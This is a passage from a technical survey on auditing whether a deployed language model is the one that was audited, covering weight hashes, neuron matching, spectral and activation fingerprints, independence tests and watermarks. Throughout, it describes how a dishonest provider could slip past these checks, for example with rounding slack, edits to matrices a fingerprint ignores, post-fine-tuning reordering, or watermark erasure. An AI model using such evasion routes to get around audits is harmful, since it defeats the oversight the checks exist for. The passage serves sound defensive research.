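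Matching still works when the weights have changed a little. Suppose light fine-tuning turns the scaled neurons of $f$ into (−1, 3.98, 1.01) and (1, −0.52, 5.97). The hash changes completely, but matching pairs each neuron with its original and finds that they have moved by about 0.02 and 0.04. However, matching requires somebody to hold both sets of weights, whereas a provider can publish a canonical hash without revealing anything else.

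*MeMark* (2026) tested matching on spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in pulses, by reordering a network's channels (groups of neurons that act as a unit) and then trying to read its watermark. The reordering changed the logits by at most 0.0000029. After the suspect model's channels were matched to those of an earlier checkpoint, at most 3.1% of the watermark's bits were wrong, even when the model had also been fine-tuned or had 90% of its connections pruned. With an unrelated model, 53.1% were wrong, about the same as guessing. This control was needed because a search over so many orderings could have found one that fit by chance.

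### Reconstructing the transformation between two language models

Matching can recover rotations as well as orderings. Zhang and Goldstein (2026), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, do this for pairs of language models without running either one. They start from the two embedding matrices, $E$ and $E'$, restricted to the tokens that both models share. If the second model is a rotated and slightly altered copy of the first, then

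$$E' \approx EU^{\top}$$

for some orthogonal matrix $U$, which is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. The best-fitting $U$ comes from the polar decomposition of $E'^{\top}E$, which splits a matrix into an orthogonal part and a stretch. The Hungarian algorithm then finds the reordering $P$ that is closest to this orthogonal part.

To decide whether the fit could be chance, Zhang and Goldstein estimate a p-value from the trace of $PU^{\top}$, the sum of its diagonal entries:

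$$p \approx d!\;e^{-\mathrm{Tr}(PU^{\top})^2/2}.$$

Here $d$ is the number of coordinates in the hidden state, and the factor $d!$ allows for the search over all orderings. With 4,096 coordinates, a perfect match has a trace of 4,096, but a trace of 250 already gives a p-value of about $10^{-552}$. If the embeddings show a significant match, the method repeats the procedure on the other weight matrices.

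On LeaFBench, a benchmark of related and unrelated language models, the method classified every pair correctly. But it counts a fine-tuned, pruned or extensively retrained copy as related, so it would flag case C, the copy that refuses less, as readily as case A, the reordered network. A positive result therefore shows that two models share a lineage, not that they compute the same function. The reconstructed transformation is more useful than the verdict for checking a deployed model, because the auditor can undo it and examine any remaining difference. Zhang and Goldstein say that their method handles scaling combined with reordering but might miss some other combinations of transformations. They consider transformations inside the attention heads extremely rare in practice, which is reassuring if the provider is honest, but an adaptive provider might use them to avoid detection.

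### Removing surplus neurons

Everything so far assumes that the two networks have the same number of neurons, or that any extra ones are easy to spot. In 2023, Yan and colleagues showed that inserting dead, duplicated or mutually cancelling neurons could defeat many watermarks in a model's weights without changing its function. They called this neural structural obfuscation. Watermark readers check for particular weights at particular positions, and the insertions move those weights.

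*Why Neural Structural Obfuscation Can't Kill White-Box Watermarks for Good!* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents CANON, a tool that reverses the insertions. CANON needs access to the weights and a set of test inputs called probes, and software must be able to trace the network's data flow in advance. It records which probes activate each channel and groups the channels with identical on–off patterns. Within each group, it looks for channels with proportional activations, adjusts their outgoing weights for scale, and adds them up. For example, if the adjusted weights are 5 and −5, they sum to zero and CANON deletes both channels, but if they are 100 and −97, it keeps one channel with a weight of 3. It then rewrites every later layer that uses these channels, including layers on other branches of the network.

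Jiang and colleagues tested CANON on four convolutional networks, which are used mainly for images, with nine watermarking schemes and five versions of the obfuscation. The insertions enlarged each layer by at least 20% and reduced the watermark readings to about 0.5, the level expected from guessing. CANON restored every reading to its original value with no loss of accuracy. It typically took around ten seconds and made no structural changes to unobfuscated copies of one of the networks.

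This 100% recovery is a narrow result. All four networks were trained on MNIST, a simple collection of handwritten digits, and the successful readings relied on a clean reference copy, to which the software matched the recovered channels. Without this match, Jiang and colleagues report fallback scores between 0.33 and 0.61 for eight of the nine schemes, probably because deleting surplus channels doesn't restore the original order of the rest. This is not a problem for an auditor with a reference copy, but the check against that copy covers only the layers that carry the watermark, so the auditor would have to extend it to the whole network.

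Language models pose a larger problem because CANON doesn't carry its rewrites across attention or layer normalization. A transformer has both in every layer, so CANON could repair little more than the inside of each feed-forward network. Relying on probes is also risky in a safety audit, because a channel that only looks dead could be part of a hidden trigger, and deleting it before the comparison would conceal the trigger. Deletion is safe only if the weights themselves show that the channel can never affect the output.

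### Where an exact hash fails

Sorting is fragile when two neurons are nearly tied. If their biases are 0.50001 and 0.50002, a rounding error can swap them, which moves all their weights to new positions and changes the hash. Kutomanov finds this weakness in every common sorting rule, whether it uses weights, biases or average activations. He proposes describing each neuron by the sample inputs that activate it, so that two neurons are similar if they respond to mostly the same inputs. This method tolerates small changes, but it gives a distance between two networks instead of a yes-or-no answer.

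Rounding can give equivalent files different hashes even without ties. Suppose two equivalent files differ by about $10^{-7}$ in each number after scaling, and the auditor rounds to steps of $10^{-4}$. Each number then has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being rounded differently in the two files. In a model with 7 billion weights, this makes about 7 million mismatches, and a single one is enough to change the hash. With 64-bit arithmetic and errors of around $10^{-16}$, the expected number of mismatches falls to 0.007. But the extra precision helps only if the provider's file retained it. The common 16-bit format bfloat16 can shift a number by up to 0.4%, so a provider that multiplies some weights by 3 and saves them in this format loses digits that the auditor can't recover. Rounding more coarsely reduces false alarms but also lets a dishonest provider alter every weight by a fraction of a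 step without changing the hash.

Some equivalent networks also differ in ways that scaling and sorting don't remove. Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, describe one source of such differences. A ReLU layer never outputs negative numbers, so the next layer only has to behave correctly for inputs of zero or more. For every $x \ge 0$,

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)+2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-1.$$

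At $x = 3$, for instance, both sides equal 5. The first neuron has reversed direction, and the second, which passes its input on unchanged, makes up the difference. The scaled weights still differ, so the hashes do too. An auditor could add a rule for this case, but Gegenfurtner and colleagues also construct networks that have extra freedom as a whole even though no pair of consecutive layers has any on its own. A procedure that works through the layers one by one would miss this.

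A mismatch therefore doesn't show that two networks compute different functions, or how large a change was. One step of fine-tuning alters the hash as completely as quantization or replacing the model does, so an auditor can't use it to tell case B from case C. *Sequencing the Neurome* (Goldfeder, Roets et al., 2024) gives an extreme example. The researchers reconstructed the weights of small hidden networks by sending them inputs and training a copy on the outputs. In one network with about 100,000 weights, none was off by more than 0.000054 once they had undone reordering and rescaling. All their reconstructions classified images exactly as the originals did, yet errors of this size would almost certainly change a hash of the weights rounded to four decimals.

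Fine-tuning can also make equivalent models diverge. Kim proves that standard training methods with the same settings don't keep two rescaled versions of a model equivalent, because a step of a given size is relatively larger for small weights. In an experiment with a model of 123.8 million weights, rescaling barely affected performance at first, but after further training the rescaled model's perplexity was 3.78 higher than the unscaled control's. Periodic rebalancing during training reduced the gap to within 0.02. An auditor who wants to repeat a provider's declared fine-tuning therefore needs the exact starting weights. Otherwise, both sides have to convert the weights and the training software's running averages to the balanced form first.

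A hash can be designed to change only slightly when the model changes slightly. *Lightweight CNN Model Hashing with Higher-Order Statistics and Chaotic Mapping* (2025) builds one for convolutional networks from statistics of each layer, such as skewness, which measures how lopsided a distribution is. Such a hash helps find copies of a model in a large collection, but a close match can't rule out a small, harmful edit.

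None of these papers reports a regulator or an AI laboratory using canonical hashes. Kutomanov mentions auditing and certification, but only as possible applications.

### How hard the general question is

Unless P equals NP, no canonical form that is quick to compute can work for every network, because comparing canonical forms would reveal whether two networks compute the same function. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) considers this equivalence problem for ReLU networks. Subtracting one network from the other reduces the problem to whether a single combined network always outputs zero. With one hidden layer, an algorithm can decide this in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size. For any fixed number of hidden layers above one, the problem is coNP-complete. If the networks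 differ, a short proof of the difference always exists, but a polynomial-time algorithm for every case would show that P equals NP.

Allowing a tolerance doesn't make the problem easier in general. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) shows that it is also coNP-complete to prove that the outputs of two ReLU networks stay within a given distance of each other on a range of inputs. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) repairs a gap in the proof and notes that the argument doesn't carry over directly to proving that two networks always rank the same answer first, where a counterexample needs another answer to score strictly higher.

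These results describe the worst case, and ordinary networks may be much easier. Gegenfurtner and colleagues give a polynomial-time test for a class of networks with two hidden layers, as long as the weights are generic, meaning free of special coincidences. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that random starting weights and standard training produce only a tiny fraction of all possible networks. They reconstructed a network with 1.6 million weights, although reconstruction is NP-hard in general. Neither result covers weights that an adaptive provider has chosen to be difficult.

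## Fingerprints read from the weights

A weight fingerprint is a quantity computed from a model's weights or internal activations. It is meant to stay the same under the known symmetries and change only slightly when someone trains the model further, whereas a canonical hash changes completely after a single step of fine-tuning. Researchers designed most fingerprints for disputes in which a company says it trained a model from scratch and another developer suspects the company of copying its model. An auditor can use them to check whether the weights on a provider's machines descend from the audited ones.

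### An invariant of the attention weights

An attention head's query and key matrices affect its scores only through their product, $X = W_QW_K^{\top}$. Suppose a provider inserts an invertible matrix $A$ between them and also reorders the coordinates of the hidden state with a permutation matrix $P$. The new matrices are

$$W_Q' = PW_QA,\qquad W_K' = PW_K(A^{-1})^{\top},$$

and their product is

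$$W_Q'W_K'^{\top} = PW_QAA^{-1}W_K^{\top}P^{\top} = PXP^{\top}.$$

$A$ has cancelled, and $P$ only rearranges the rows and columns of $X$. If the singular value decomposition of $X$ is $U\Sigma V^{\top}$, then $PXP^{\top} = (PU)\Sigma(PV)^{\top}$. The columns of $PU$ and $PV$ still have length one and are at right angles to each other within each matrix, so this is also a singular value decomposition. Since $\Sigma$ is unchanged, $X$ and $PXP^{\top}$ have the same list of singular values, called the spectrum.

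In a small example, the hidden state has two coordinates, the head has one, $W_Q$ is the column (3, 4) and $W_K$ is the column (1, 0). The only nonzero singular value of $W_Q W_K^\top$ is the product of the columns' lengths, $5 \times 1 = 5$. If the provider doubles the query column, halves the key column and swaps the coordinates in both, the columns become (8, 6) and (0, 0.5). Their lengths are now 10 and 0.5, so the singular value is still $10 \times 0.5 = 5$.

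Fine-tuning does change the spectrum, but a theorem known as Weyl's inequality limits how much. If training adds $\Delta X$ to the product, then

$$|\sigma_i(X+\Delta X)-\sigma_i(X)| \le \|\Delta X\|_2,$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the $i$-th singular value and the right-hand side is the largest singular value of the change. If that is 0.1, the 5 in the example ends up between 4.9 and 5.1.

However, two models with equal spectra can compute different functions, because the spectrum leaves out most of what the matrix does. For example, the columns (5, 0) and (1, 0) also give a singular value of 5, but a head with these weights scores tokens differently.

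An honest provider can also change the spectrum without changing the function. For example, a provider who merges RMSNorm's multipliers into the next matrices before applying a rotation rescales the rows of $W_Q$ and $W_K$. To avoid a false alarm, an auditor should merge the multipliers in both models before computing anything.

### SELF, GhostSpec and their disagreement with a rival

*SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025) builds a fingerprint from this product. It computes the product for a whole layer, with all heads together, and also uses the eigenvalues of $W_Q^{\top}W_K$, which the same weight changes preserve. SELF keeps the 256 largest singular values and the 256 largest eigenvalues from each of the first eight layers and scales each list to unit length, giving 4,096 numbers per model. The distance between two models is the sum of the absolute differences between these numbers, and a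 distance below 24 counts as evidence of shared lineage.

*Ghost in the Transformer* (Wang, Ma et al., 2026) introduces GhostSpec, which compares models using the singular values of the query–key and value–output products in every layer. It drops the smallest values, aligns the layers if one model is deeper than the other, and converts the average distance into a similarity score, which is only about 0.976 even for a perfect match.

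The table shows how the two fingerprints respond to changes. The reference model is Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, except in the SELF reordering test, which used the smaller OPT-1.3B.

| Compared model | SELF distance | GhostSpec similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Reordered copy | 0.0049 | 0.9761 |
| Copy quantized to 4 bits | 0.0156 | – |
| Vicuna, fine-tuned for chat | 0.8598 | 0.9760 |
| Llemma, retrained on mathematics | 12.7050 | 0.9532 |
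| Sheared-Llama, pruned to 1.3 billion weights and retrained | 16.8061 | 0.8886 |
| An unrelated model | 34.5286 (Mistral-7B) | 0.5025 (OPT-6.7B) |

SELF classified 99.6% of model pairs correctly on LeaFBench, the benchmark that Zhang and Goldstein used for their reconstruction method. GhostSpec reached an F1 score of 0.987 on its own set of 55 pairs. (F1 penalizes both missed relatives and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1.) Both figures are probably optimistic because each group chose its threshold using the same models it tested on.

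Zhang, Prasad and colleagues (2026) got much worse results from GhostSpec in *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models*. They compared Llama-2-7B with six unrelated models, and GhostSpec gave four of them similarities between 0.80 and 0.94. Three of these four have the same architecture as Llama-2-7B but come from separate training runs. Wang and colleagues had first tested their idea on unrelated models with different architectures, which are easier to tell apart. To measure a fingerprint's false-alarm rate, an auditor should therefore include independently trained models of the same architecture in the test.

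The method in *Spectral Signatures* describes the shape of each matrix's spectrum by a single number. It sorts the eigenvalues $\lambda_1 \le \dots \le \lambda_n$ of $W^{\top}W$ and estimates how quickly the upper half thins out:

$$\alpha = 1 + \frac{k}{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln(\lambda_{n-i+1}/\lambda_{n-k})},\qquad k = n/2.$$

Multiplying $W$ by a constant does not change the ratios, and reordering or rotating it does not change the eigenvalues. Inserting a general matrix between value and output would change $\alpha$, because $\alpha$ is computed from each matrix separately and not from their product. With seven matrices per layer, a 32-layer model has 224 values of $\alpha$. The similarity of two models is the average rank correlation between their lists of values.

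Given 128 derived models and eight possible ancestors, this method picked the right ancestor 98.44% of the time. However, it gave the original LLaMA-7B, which Meta trained separately, a similarity of 0.92 to Llama-2-7B, while a copy of Llama-2-7B with 30% of its weights removed scored only 0.89. No threshold can accept the pruned copy and reject the separately trained model. Choosing the nearest of eight candidates is easier because the true ancestor is always among them. An auditor can't assume this, since the provider may be running a model the auditor doesn't know about.

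### Centred kernel alignment

Fingerprints can also come from a model's activations. REEF, a method from 2024, runs two models on the same inputs and compares their hidden states at one layer. These hidden states may have different numbers of coordinates in an unknown order, so REEF uses centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares relations between inputs instead of individual coordinates.

Let $X$ and $Y$ be the hidden states of the two models, with one row for each of $n$ inputs. The matrices $K = XX^{\top}$ and $L = YY^{\top}$ record how similarly each model represents every pair of inputs. With $H = I - \frac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top}$, which subtracts averages,

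$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,K)\,\mathrm{HSIC}(L,L)}},\qquad \mathrm{HSIC}(K,L) = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(KHLH)}{(n-1)^2}.$$

CKA lies between 0 and 1. If the second model is a rotated or reordered copy of the first, then $Y = XR$ with $RR^{\top} = I$, so $YY^{\top} = XRR^{\top}X^{\top} = XX^{\top}$ and CKA is exactly 1.

A high CKA score doesn't necessarily mean shared lineage. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) generated two unrelated sets of random numbers, each with 200 samples and 8,192 coordinates, and got a CKA of 0.976. REEF also uses 200 inputs. With so few samples and so many coordinates, each sample resembles only itself within its set, and the formula counts this shared pattern as agreement between the sets. A known correction reduced the score to 0.001.

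The correction doesn't solve the problem for trained models. Tang and colleagues compared seven models with no common ancestor and found corrected scores from 0.61 to 0.80, although under REEF, only scores below 0.5 indicate that models are unrelated. When they replaced all the weights with random ones, the average score fell from 0.69 to 0.46. Training therefore makes models more alike, probably because they learn similar tasks from similar text.

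The scores also depend on the reference model and the inputs. In Wang and colleagues' tests, REEF gave Llama-2-7B's relatives scores of 0.93 or more and two unrelated models 0.27 or less. With Mistral-7B as the reference, the unrelated Yi-1.5-6B scored 0.83, almost as high as an enlarged version of Mistral-7B at 0.85. Zhang, Xu and Zheng found that Llama-2-7B's scores with seven unrelated models ranged from 0.19 to 0.24 on one set of questions but from 0.59 to 0.68 on another set of texts. Whoever chooses the texts can influence the result, so the provider and the auditor should agree in advance on the texts or on a rule for drawing them at random.

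Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *FNF*, found that CKA made errors in both directions. It gave ChatGLM2-6B and LLaMA3-8B, two unrelated models, a score of 0.9071. It gave Mistral-7B and SOLAR-10.7B only 0.3226, although SOLAR's developers built it from Mistral's weights by expanding 32 layers to 48 and training the result further. Liu and colleagues call this "weight repackaging". The expansion alone can't explain the low score, because CKA gave Mistral-11B, which was enlarged in the same way, 0.9923.

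Their own method, FNF, uses a technique from brain imaging. It runs both models on ten text samples and uses independent component analysis, which separates mixed signals, to find 64 groups of neurons in each model that tend to activate together. It then tracks each group's average activity from token to token, computes the rank correlation between each group in one model and each group in the other, and reports the highest. Mistral and SOLAR scored 0.5743, and ChatGLM2 and LLaMA3 scored 0.3221, so a threshold of 0.5 correctly classifies the first pair as related and the second as unrelated. Reordered copies scored above 0.99, and copies with half their weights pruned scored from 0.50 to 0.97.

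FNF's margin is narrow. The highest score for an unrelated pair was 0.3765, and the lowest for a pruned copy was 0.5007. The highest of 4,096 correlations tends to be well above zero even for unrelated models. Tang and colleagues propose a different remedy, TrFP, which compares how the hidden state changes from layer to layer, using the size of each update, its difference from the next update, and the state's distance from its starting point. They report that it separates related from unrelated models even after fine-tuning, pruning, quantization, merging and reordering.

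### Testing whether two models were trained separately

None of the scores above comes with a probability of seeing it by chance. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, designed a test that does. Its null hypothesis is that the two models' weights are statistically independent, which holds if they started training from separate random weights. Their procedure is as follows:

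1. Compute some measure of similarity between the two models, such as how close their weights are.
2. Reorder the first model's neurons at random, without changing its function, and compute the similarity again.
3. Repeat this $T$ times and count the reorderings, $c$, that are at least as similar to the second model as the original was.
4. Report the p-value $(1+c)/(T+1)$.

This works because random initialization and standard training both treat all neurons in a layer alike, so every ordering of the finished model's neurons was equally likely. If the second model is independent, the first model's actual order is no more likely to fit it well than a shuffled one. If the second model descends from the first, its neurons are still in the inherited order, so the actual order fits far better than any shuffle. The p-value is exact regardless of what data the developers used or how the second model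 was trained.

With 99 reorderings, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01. To get smaller ones without millions of repetitions, Zhu and colleagues pair each neuron in one model with a similar neuron in the other, using the best one-to-one matching, and check whether the pairing follows the original order. If neuron $i$ of $h$ matches neuron $\pi(i)$, the rank correlation is

$$r = 1-\frac{6\sum_i(\pi(i)-i)^2}{h(h^2-1)}.$$

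If neurons 1, 2, 3, 4 in one model match neurons 1, 2, 3, 4 in the other, $r$ is 1. If they match 3, 1, 4, 2, the squared differences add up to 10 and $r$ is 0. For independent models the pairing is a random shuffle, so a standard formula converts $r$ into a p-value. The test then combines the p-values of all the layers into one.

Zhu and colleagues ran the tests on 21 models with the Llama-7B architecture, which form 210 pairs. They identified all 69 dependent pairs, and the matching tests gave p-values below $2.2\times10^{-308}$, the lower limit of normal 64-bit floating-point numbers. One dependent pair was Llama 2 and Llemma, which was trained on another 750 billion tokens, over a third as many as Llama 2 itself. Comparing the models' output probabilities could not replace these tests, because CodeLlama, a descendant of Llama 2, diverged from it more than the separately trained LLaMA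 did.

They also trained two models on the same data with the same method but different random starting weights. The p-values showed no consistent sign of dependence at any of four stages of training, so similar training alone doesn't cause the test to falsely indicate a common origin.

A provider can defeat this version by reordering the neurons after fine-tuning, which removes the inherited order. The robust version relies on each SwiGLU neuron having both a gate and an up value. It matches the two models' neurons once by gate value and once by up value, then checks whether the two matchings agree. Reordering moves both values together, so it changes both matchings in the same way. For independent models, there is no reason for the matchings to agree.

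There is no proof that the robust test gives valid p-values, and the test relies on a conjecture that the gates generally can't be reordered separately without changing the output. But the experimental evidence is good. The results for the 141 independent pairs were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as true p-values would be, and the results for every dependent pair were practically zero. Zhu and colleagues also replaced each of Vicuna's 32 feed-forward networks in turn with one twice as wide, trained from scratch to imitate the original. The test still linked every replacement to Llama 2.

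It is less clear whether these methods would work against a provider that adapts to them. Zhang, Xu and Zheng trained Llama-2-7B specifically to change its SELF fingerprint, and the distance stayed below 17 even as the model became much worse at predicting text. Wang and colleagues report that GhostSpec's spectrum is similarly difficult to alter without harming a model. However, both groups were testing their own methods. Zhu and colleagues found ways to evade HuRef without changing a model's outputs. HuRef is an earlier fingerprint that, like SELF and GhostSpec, relies on products of weight matrices.

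### A relative of the audited model is not the audited model

A fingerprint that survives fine-tuning accepts case C, the copy that refuses less, as does Zhang and Goldstein's reconstruction method. Better engineering won't change this, because the fingerprint is meant to survive fine-tuning. GhostSpec gives Llama-2-7B a similarity of 0.9761 to a reordered copy of itself and 0.9760 to Vicuna, which behaves quite differently. A positive result is therefore evidence that two models share a lineage, but not that they are the same model.

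Zhang, Xu and Zheng used SELF to measure the distance from the base model Qwen2.5-7B to its official instruction-tuned version and to an "abliterated" version, meaning one whose refusals somebody has removed. Both distances were 0.6330. SELF uses only the query and key weights of the first eight layers, so whoever removed the refusals probably started from the instruction-tuned model and edited only matrices that SELF doesn't use.

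A stricter threshold would catch ordinary fine-tuning but not every edit. Reordering, changes of basis and quantization moved SELF's fingerprint by no more than 0.026, whereas the smallest distance for a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B was 0.456, so an auditor could set the threshold between these values. An edit confined to, for example, the feed-forward networks leaves the distance at exactly zero, so no threshold would catch it.

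*Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) introduces a measure that does react to fine-tuning and covers all the main matrices of a transformer. For each matrix, it takes the 256 leading columns of $U$ from the singular value decomposition, which are the directions where the matrix acts most strongly. If $U_a$ and $U_b$ hold these columns for the two models, the singular values of $U_a^{\top}U_b$ are the cosines of the angles between the two sets of directions. A value of 1 means that a direction hasn't turned. The score averages the three smallest values in each matrix, then concentrates on the layers that have turned most.

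Three older fingerprints gave base models and their fine-tuned versions similarities of at least 0.996. The new score was 0.823 for Qwen2.5-7B and its instruction-tuned version, and only 0.184 for Qwen3-4B and its reasoning version. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on a public instruction dataset, the score fell from 0.976 with a tenth of the data to 0.889 with all of it.

From this, an auditor can learn that somebody has trained the model further and roughly how much, but not what the training changed. All the low scores above come from ordinary official releases, and a small, targeted edit might score higher than any of them. The measure also depends on the order of the coordinates, so the auditor would first have to align the models, for example with the matching methods from the previous section. Once the models are aligned, comparing their weights directly gives much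 stronger evidence than any fingerprint that they are the same.

Fingerprints are more useful to the auditor when they don't match. A distance far outside the range for known descendants is good evidence that the provider has loaded a model from another family, and the auditor can get this evidence without a record of how the provider rewrote the weights.

### Distillation, heavy retraining and new architectures

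Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. Weight fingerprints generally don't link the two if the student started from its own random weights. Zhu and colleagues count such a pair as independent by definition, because their hypothesis concerns only the starting weights. Zhang, Xu and Zheng report that SELF works on three distilled DeepSeek models, with distances below 5, but they measured the distance to the Qwen and Llama models on which DeepSeek had built the students. Their result shows that SELF can still link a student to its starting model after distillation. It doesn't show whether SELF can detect the teacher.

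Heavy retraining weakens a fingerprint gradually. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which its developer trained extensively on code, is 20.98 from its base model on SELF's scale, close to the threshold of 24. A version of Sheared-Llama that developers had pruned to 1.3 billion weights but not yet retrained is at 23.25. The closest unrelated model in the same tests was at 34.5, so a gap remains, but it is much smaller than for ordinary fine-tuning.

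Merging can dilute ancestry further. SELF and the two other fingerprints in the comparison failed to recognize a model that contains only a small share of TinyLlama's weights.

Methods that compare layers one by one have trouble when the architecture changes, but several newer methods can handle such changes. Zhu and colleagues applied their robust test to every pair of layers in Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B, which Meta had made by pruning the larger model. They could identify which layer of the larger model each layer of the smaller one came from, and which of the 14,336 neurons in a layer had probably survived among the smaller model's 8,192. GPT-2 has no gates, so to compare it with a fine-tuned version, they trained a gated stand-in for a feed-forward network in each model and compared the stand-ins. The result was $3\times10^{-61}$.

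Testing components separately matters for audits because a model can take only some of its weights from another model. StripedHyena-Nous-7B, for example, shares its embeddings and some attention matrices with Mistral-7B but also has layers of its own. A single score for the whole model would not show which parts are shared.

Models of different sizes from the same series are harder to classify, because they share a design and a training recipe but not necessarily any weights. Chen and colleagues treat them as a separate category. Their coarser measure, Trace, computes the Frobenius norm of each matrix and correlates how the two models' norms vary from layer to layer. The average score was 0.31 for independent models and 0.65 for models in the same series, while models with a common base always scored at least 0.997. The gap is clear, but about half of the more than 110 pairs in the study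 were near-copies that the researchers made by adding slight noise to the weights. A provider could also change the score by rescaling matrices, since Trace depends directly on their size.

### Who needs access to the weights

All these methods need white-box access to the deployed model, or something close to it, so a customer who receives only its answers can't use them. SELF, GhostSpec and *Spectral Signatures* need only the weights. CKA, FNF, TrFP and the robust independence test also require running both models on the same inputs and recording their internal activations.

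The auditor doesn't always need to keep a full reference copy of the model. A SELF fingerprint has only 4,096 numbers, so an auditor could compute it during the audit, store it and compare it with a later one. The provider shouldn't compute the later fingerprint unsupervised, because a dishonest provider could use the audited file while another model answers the public. Zhang, Xu and Zheng assume instead that a trusted third party gets temporary access to both sets of weights. Even then, the auditor needs separate evidence that the file the third party received is the one producing the answers.

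## Marks planted in the model

The fingerprints in the previous section rely on whatever training happened to leave in the weights. A developer can also deliberately put a mark into a model and look for it later. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines a watermark as something that somebody embeds and later checks for with a secret key, and a fingerprint as a property that the model already has. Usage varies, and researchers have published the same technique as both "instructional fingerprinting" and "backdoor watermarking". Developers plant marks in the weights, in the model's answer to a secret question, or in the statistics of the text it writes.

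### A message in the weights

The first weight watermarks, in 2017, added a term to the training objective that pushed the weights towards values encoding a chosen message. For example, a secret key might select 1,000 weights and assign each a plus or minus sign. In an unmarked model, the sum of the signed weights is about as likely to be positive as negative. Training can push the sum well above zero to store a 1, or well below zero to store a 0, while barely changing any single weight. A longer message uses one such sum per bit, and anyone with the key and the weights can read it. An unrelated model would match a 64-bit message by chance about once in $10^{19}$ cases.

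*LineageMark* (2026) uses signs in this way to record who contributed to a model. Its test model of 1.3 billion weights held four contributors' marks at once. All four were fully readable after 8-bit quantization and after five kinds of light fine-tuning, and more than 90% of each was readable after 4-bit quantization. Inserting surplus neurons, as described earlier, can scramble many weight watermarks, although CANON reversed the scrambling in small image networks.

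A match is good evidence that the file descends from the marked one. Like a weight fingerprint, the mark can be checked only with white-box access and does not show what has happened to the model since.

### Symmetries as the carrier

Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Functional Invariants to Watermark Large Transformers*, found a way to write a message without any training. Their developer gives one model to many recipients and wants to know whose copy has leaked. Each recipient gets the same function in a different arrangement of weights:

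1. For each layer, the developer draws 256 transformations that preserve the function, such as reorderings of the neurons, and numbers them. Choosing one of them stores one byte.
2. Each recipient has an identifier, which is a list of bytes. The developer applies the transformation that each byte selects.
3. To read a leaked copy, the developer applies all 256 transformations to the original weights of each layer and finds the result with the smallest squared difference from the leaked weights.
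4. The developer compares the recovered bytes with every recipient's identifier, allowing for some errors.

The two-neuron network $f$ from earlier, with neurons (2, −1, 3) and (−1, 4, 1), can store one bit in the order of its neurons, with 0 for the original order and 1 for the swapped order. Suppose a leaked and slightly retrained copy contains (−0.98, 4.02, 1.01) and (2.01, −1.02, 2.97), in that order. Its squared differences sum to 76.2 from the original order and 0.0023 from the swapped order, so the bit is 1.

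Fernandez and colleagues tested this on LLaMA models using reorderings, rescalings and the rotations of queries and keys that rotary encoding permits. Together, these changes store 160 bytes in the 7-billion-weight version. The team recovered every byte after fine-tuning and after pruning half the weights. After quantization to 3 bits, a quick reading of only 100 rows of each matrix recovered 70% of the bytes, and a full reading recovered 99.4%. Even the quick reading was more than enough, since 8 correct bytes out of 64 give a p-value of about $10^{-8}$. The fine-tuning result comes from a single model, while the others are averages over 100 models.

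Rounding caused marked and original models with 16-bit weights to produce different next tokens 0.2% of the time when the mark used one type of symmetry, and 1.77% when it used all three. Fernandez and colleagues also acknowledge that a recipient who knows the method can erase the signature without reducing the model's performance. The owner could still recognize the model but could not identify the recipient.

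This signature is sensitive to the wrong changes for an auditor's purposes. Two copies with different signatures are an example of case A, the reordered network, which the auditor should accept. Case C, the copy fine-tuned to refuse less, would probably keep the audited model's signature. The signature could still help an inspector with white-box access tell whether a careless provider has loaded the certified release or another copy of the same model.

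*Invariant-Based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a mark designed to withstand rearrangement of the weights. Like SELF, the method starts from the product of the query and key matrices. The owner computes a matrix $A$ from this product and the embeddings of some chosen tokens, then adjusts the embeddings of 50 other tokens so that multiplying $A$ by each one, after a secret reordering of its coordinates, gives roughly zero. To read the mark, the owner uses the unmarked model to restore the original order of the coordinates, recomputes $A$, and checks whether the secret reorderings give results closer to zero than random ones do. In one setting, the secret reordering must rank in the best 20% for at least 30 of the 50 tokens. With 100,000 users, the calculated chance that at least one wrong key passes is 0.007%.

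Guo and colleagues claim that the mark survives fine-tuning, pruning, quantization, reordering, rescaling, inserted matrices and attempts by several recipients to average it away, but the evidence is uneven. Detection stayed at 100% after quantization, except for Gemma-2B at 4 bits with many users, where it fell to 84%. Detection also declined when they pruned more than 30% of the neurons, although the model's accuracy had dropped sharply by then too. They calculated the 99.96% success rate after fine-tuning by assuming that each token independently has an 80% chance of ranking in the best 20%. The mark can also withstand only a limited number of colluding recipients.

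Unlike a symmetry signature, this mark changes the function the model computes. Llama3-8B's average score on ten benchmarks stayed within half a point of the original 65.56, but its score on a test of word meanings rose from 36.83 to as much as 39.5. Auditors who had measured that ability would need to repeat the audit.

### A secret question with a trained-in answer

A model's owner can check for a trigger-response mark through an ordinary customer account. *Construction-Driven Injection* (2026) defines the mark as a pair $(x, y)$, where $x$ is a trigger prompt and $y$ is the target answer. The owner sends $x$ to a suspect service and checks whether the output begins with $y$. For example, *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme called EditMF that teaches a model the name of the protagonist in an invented novel by an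 invented author.

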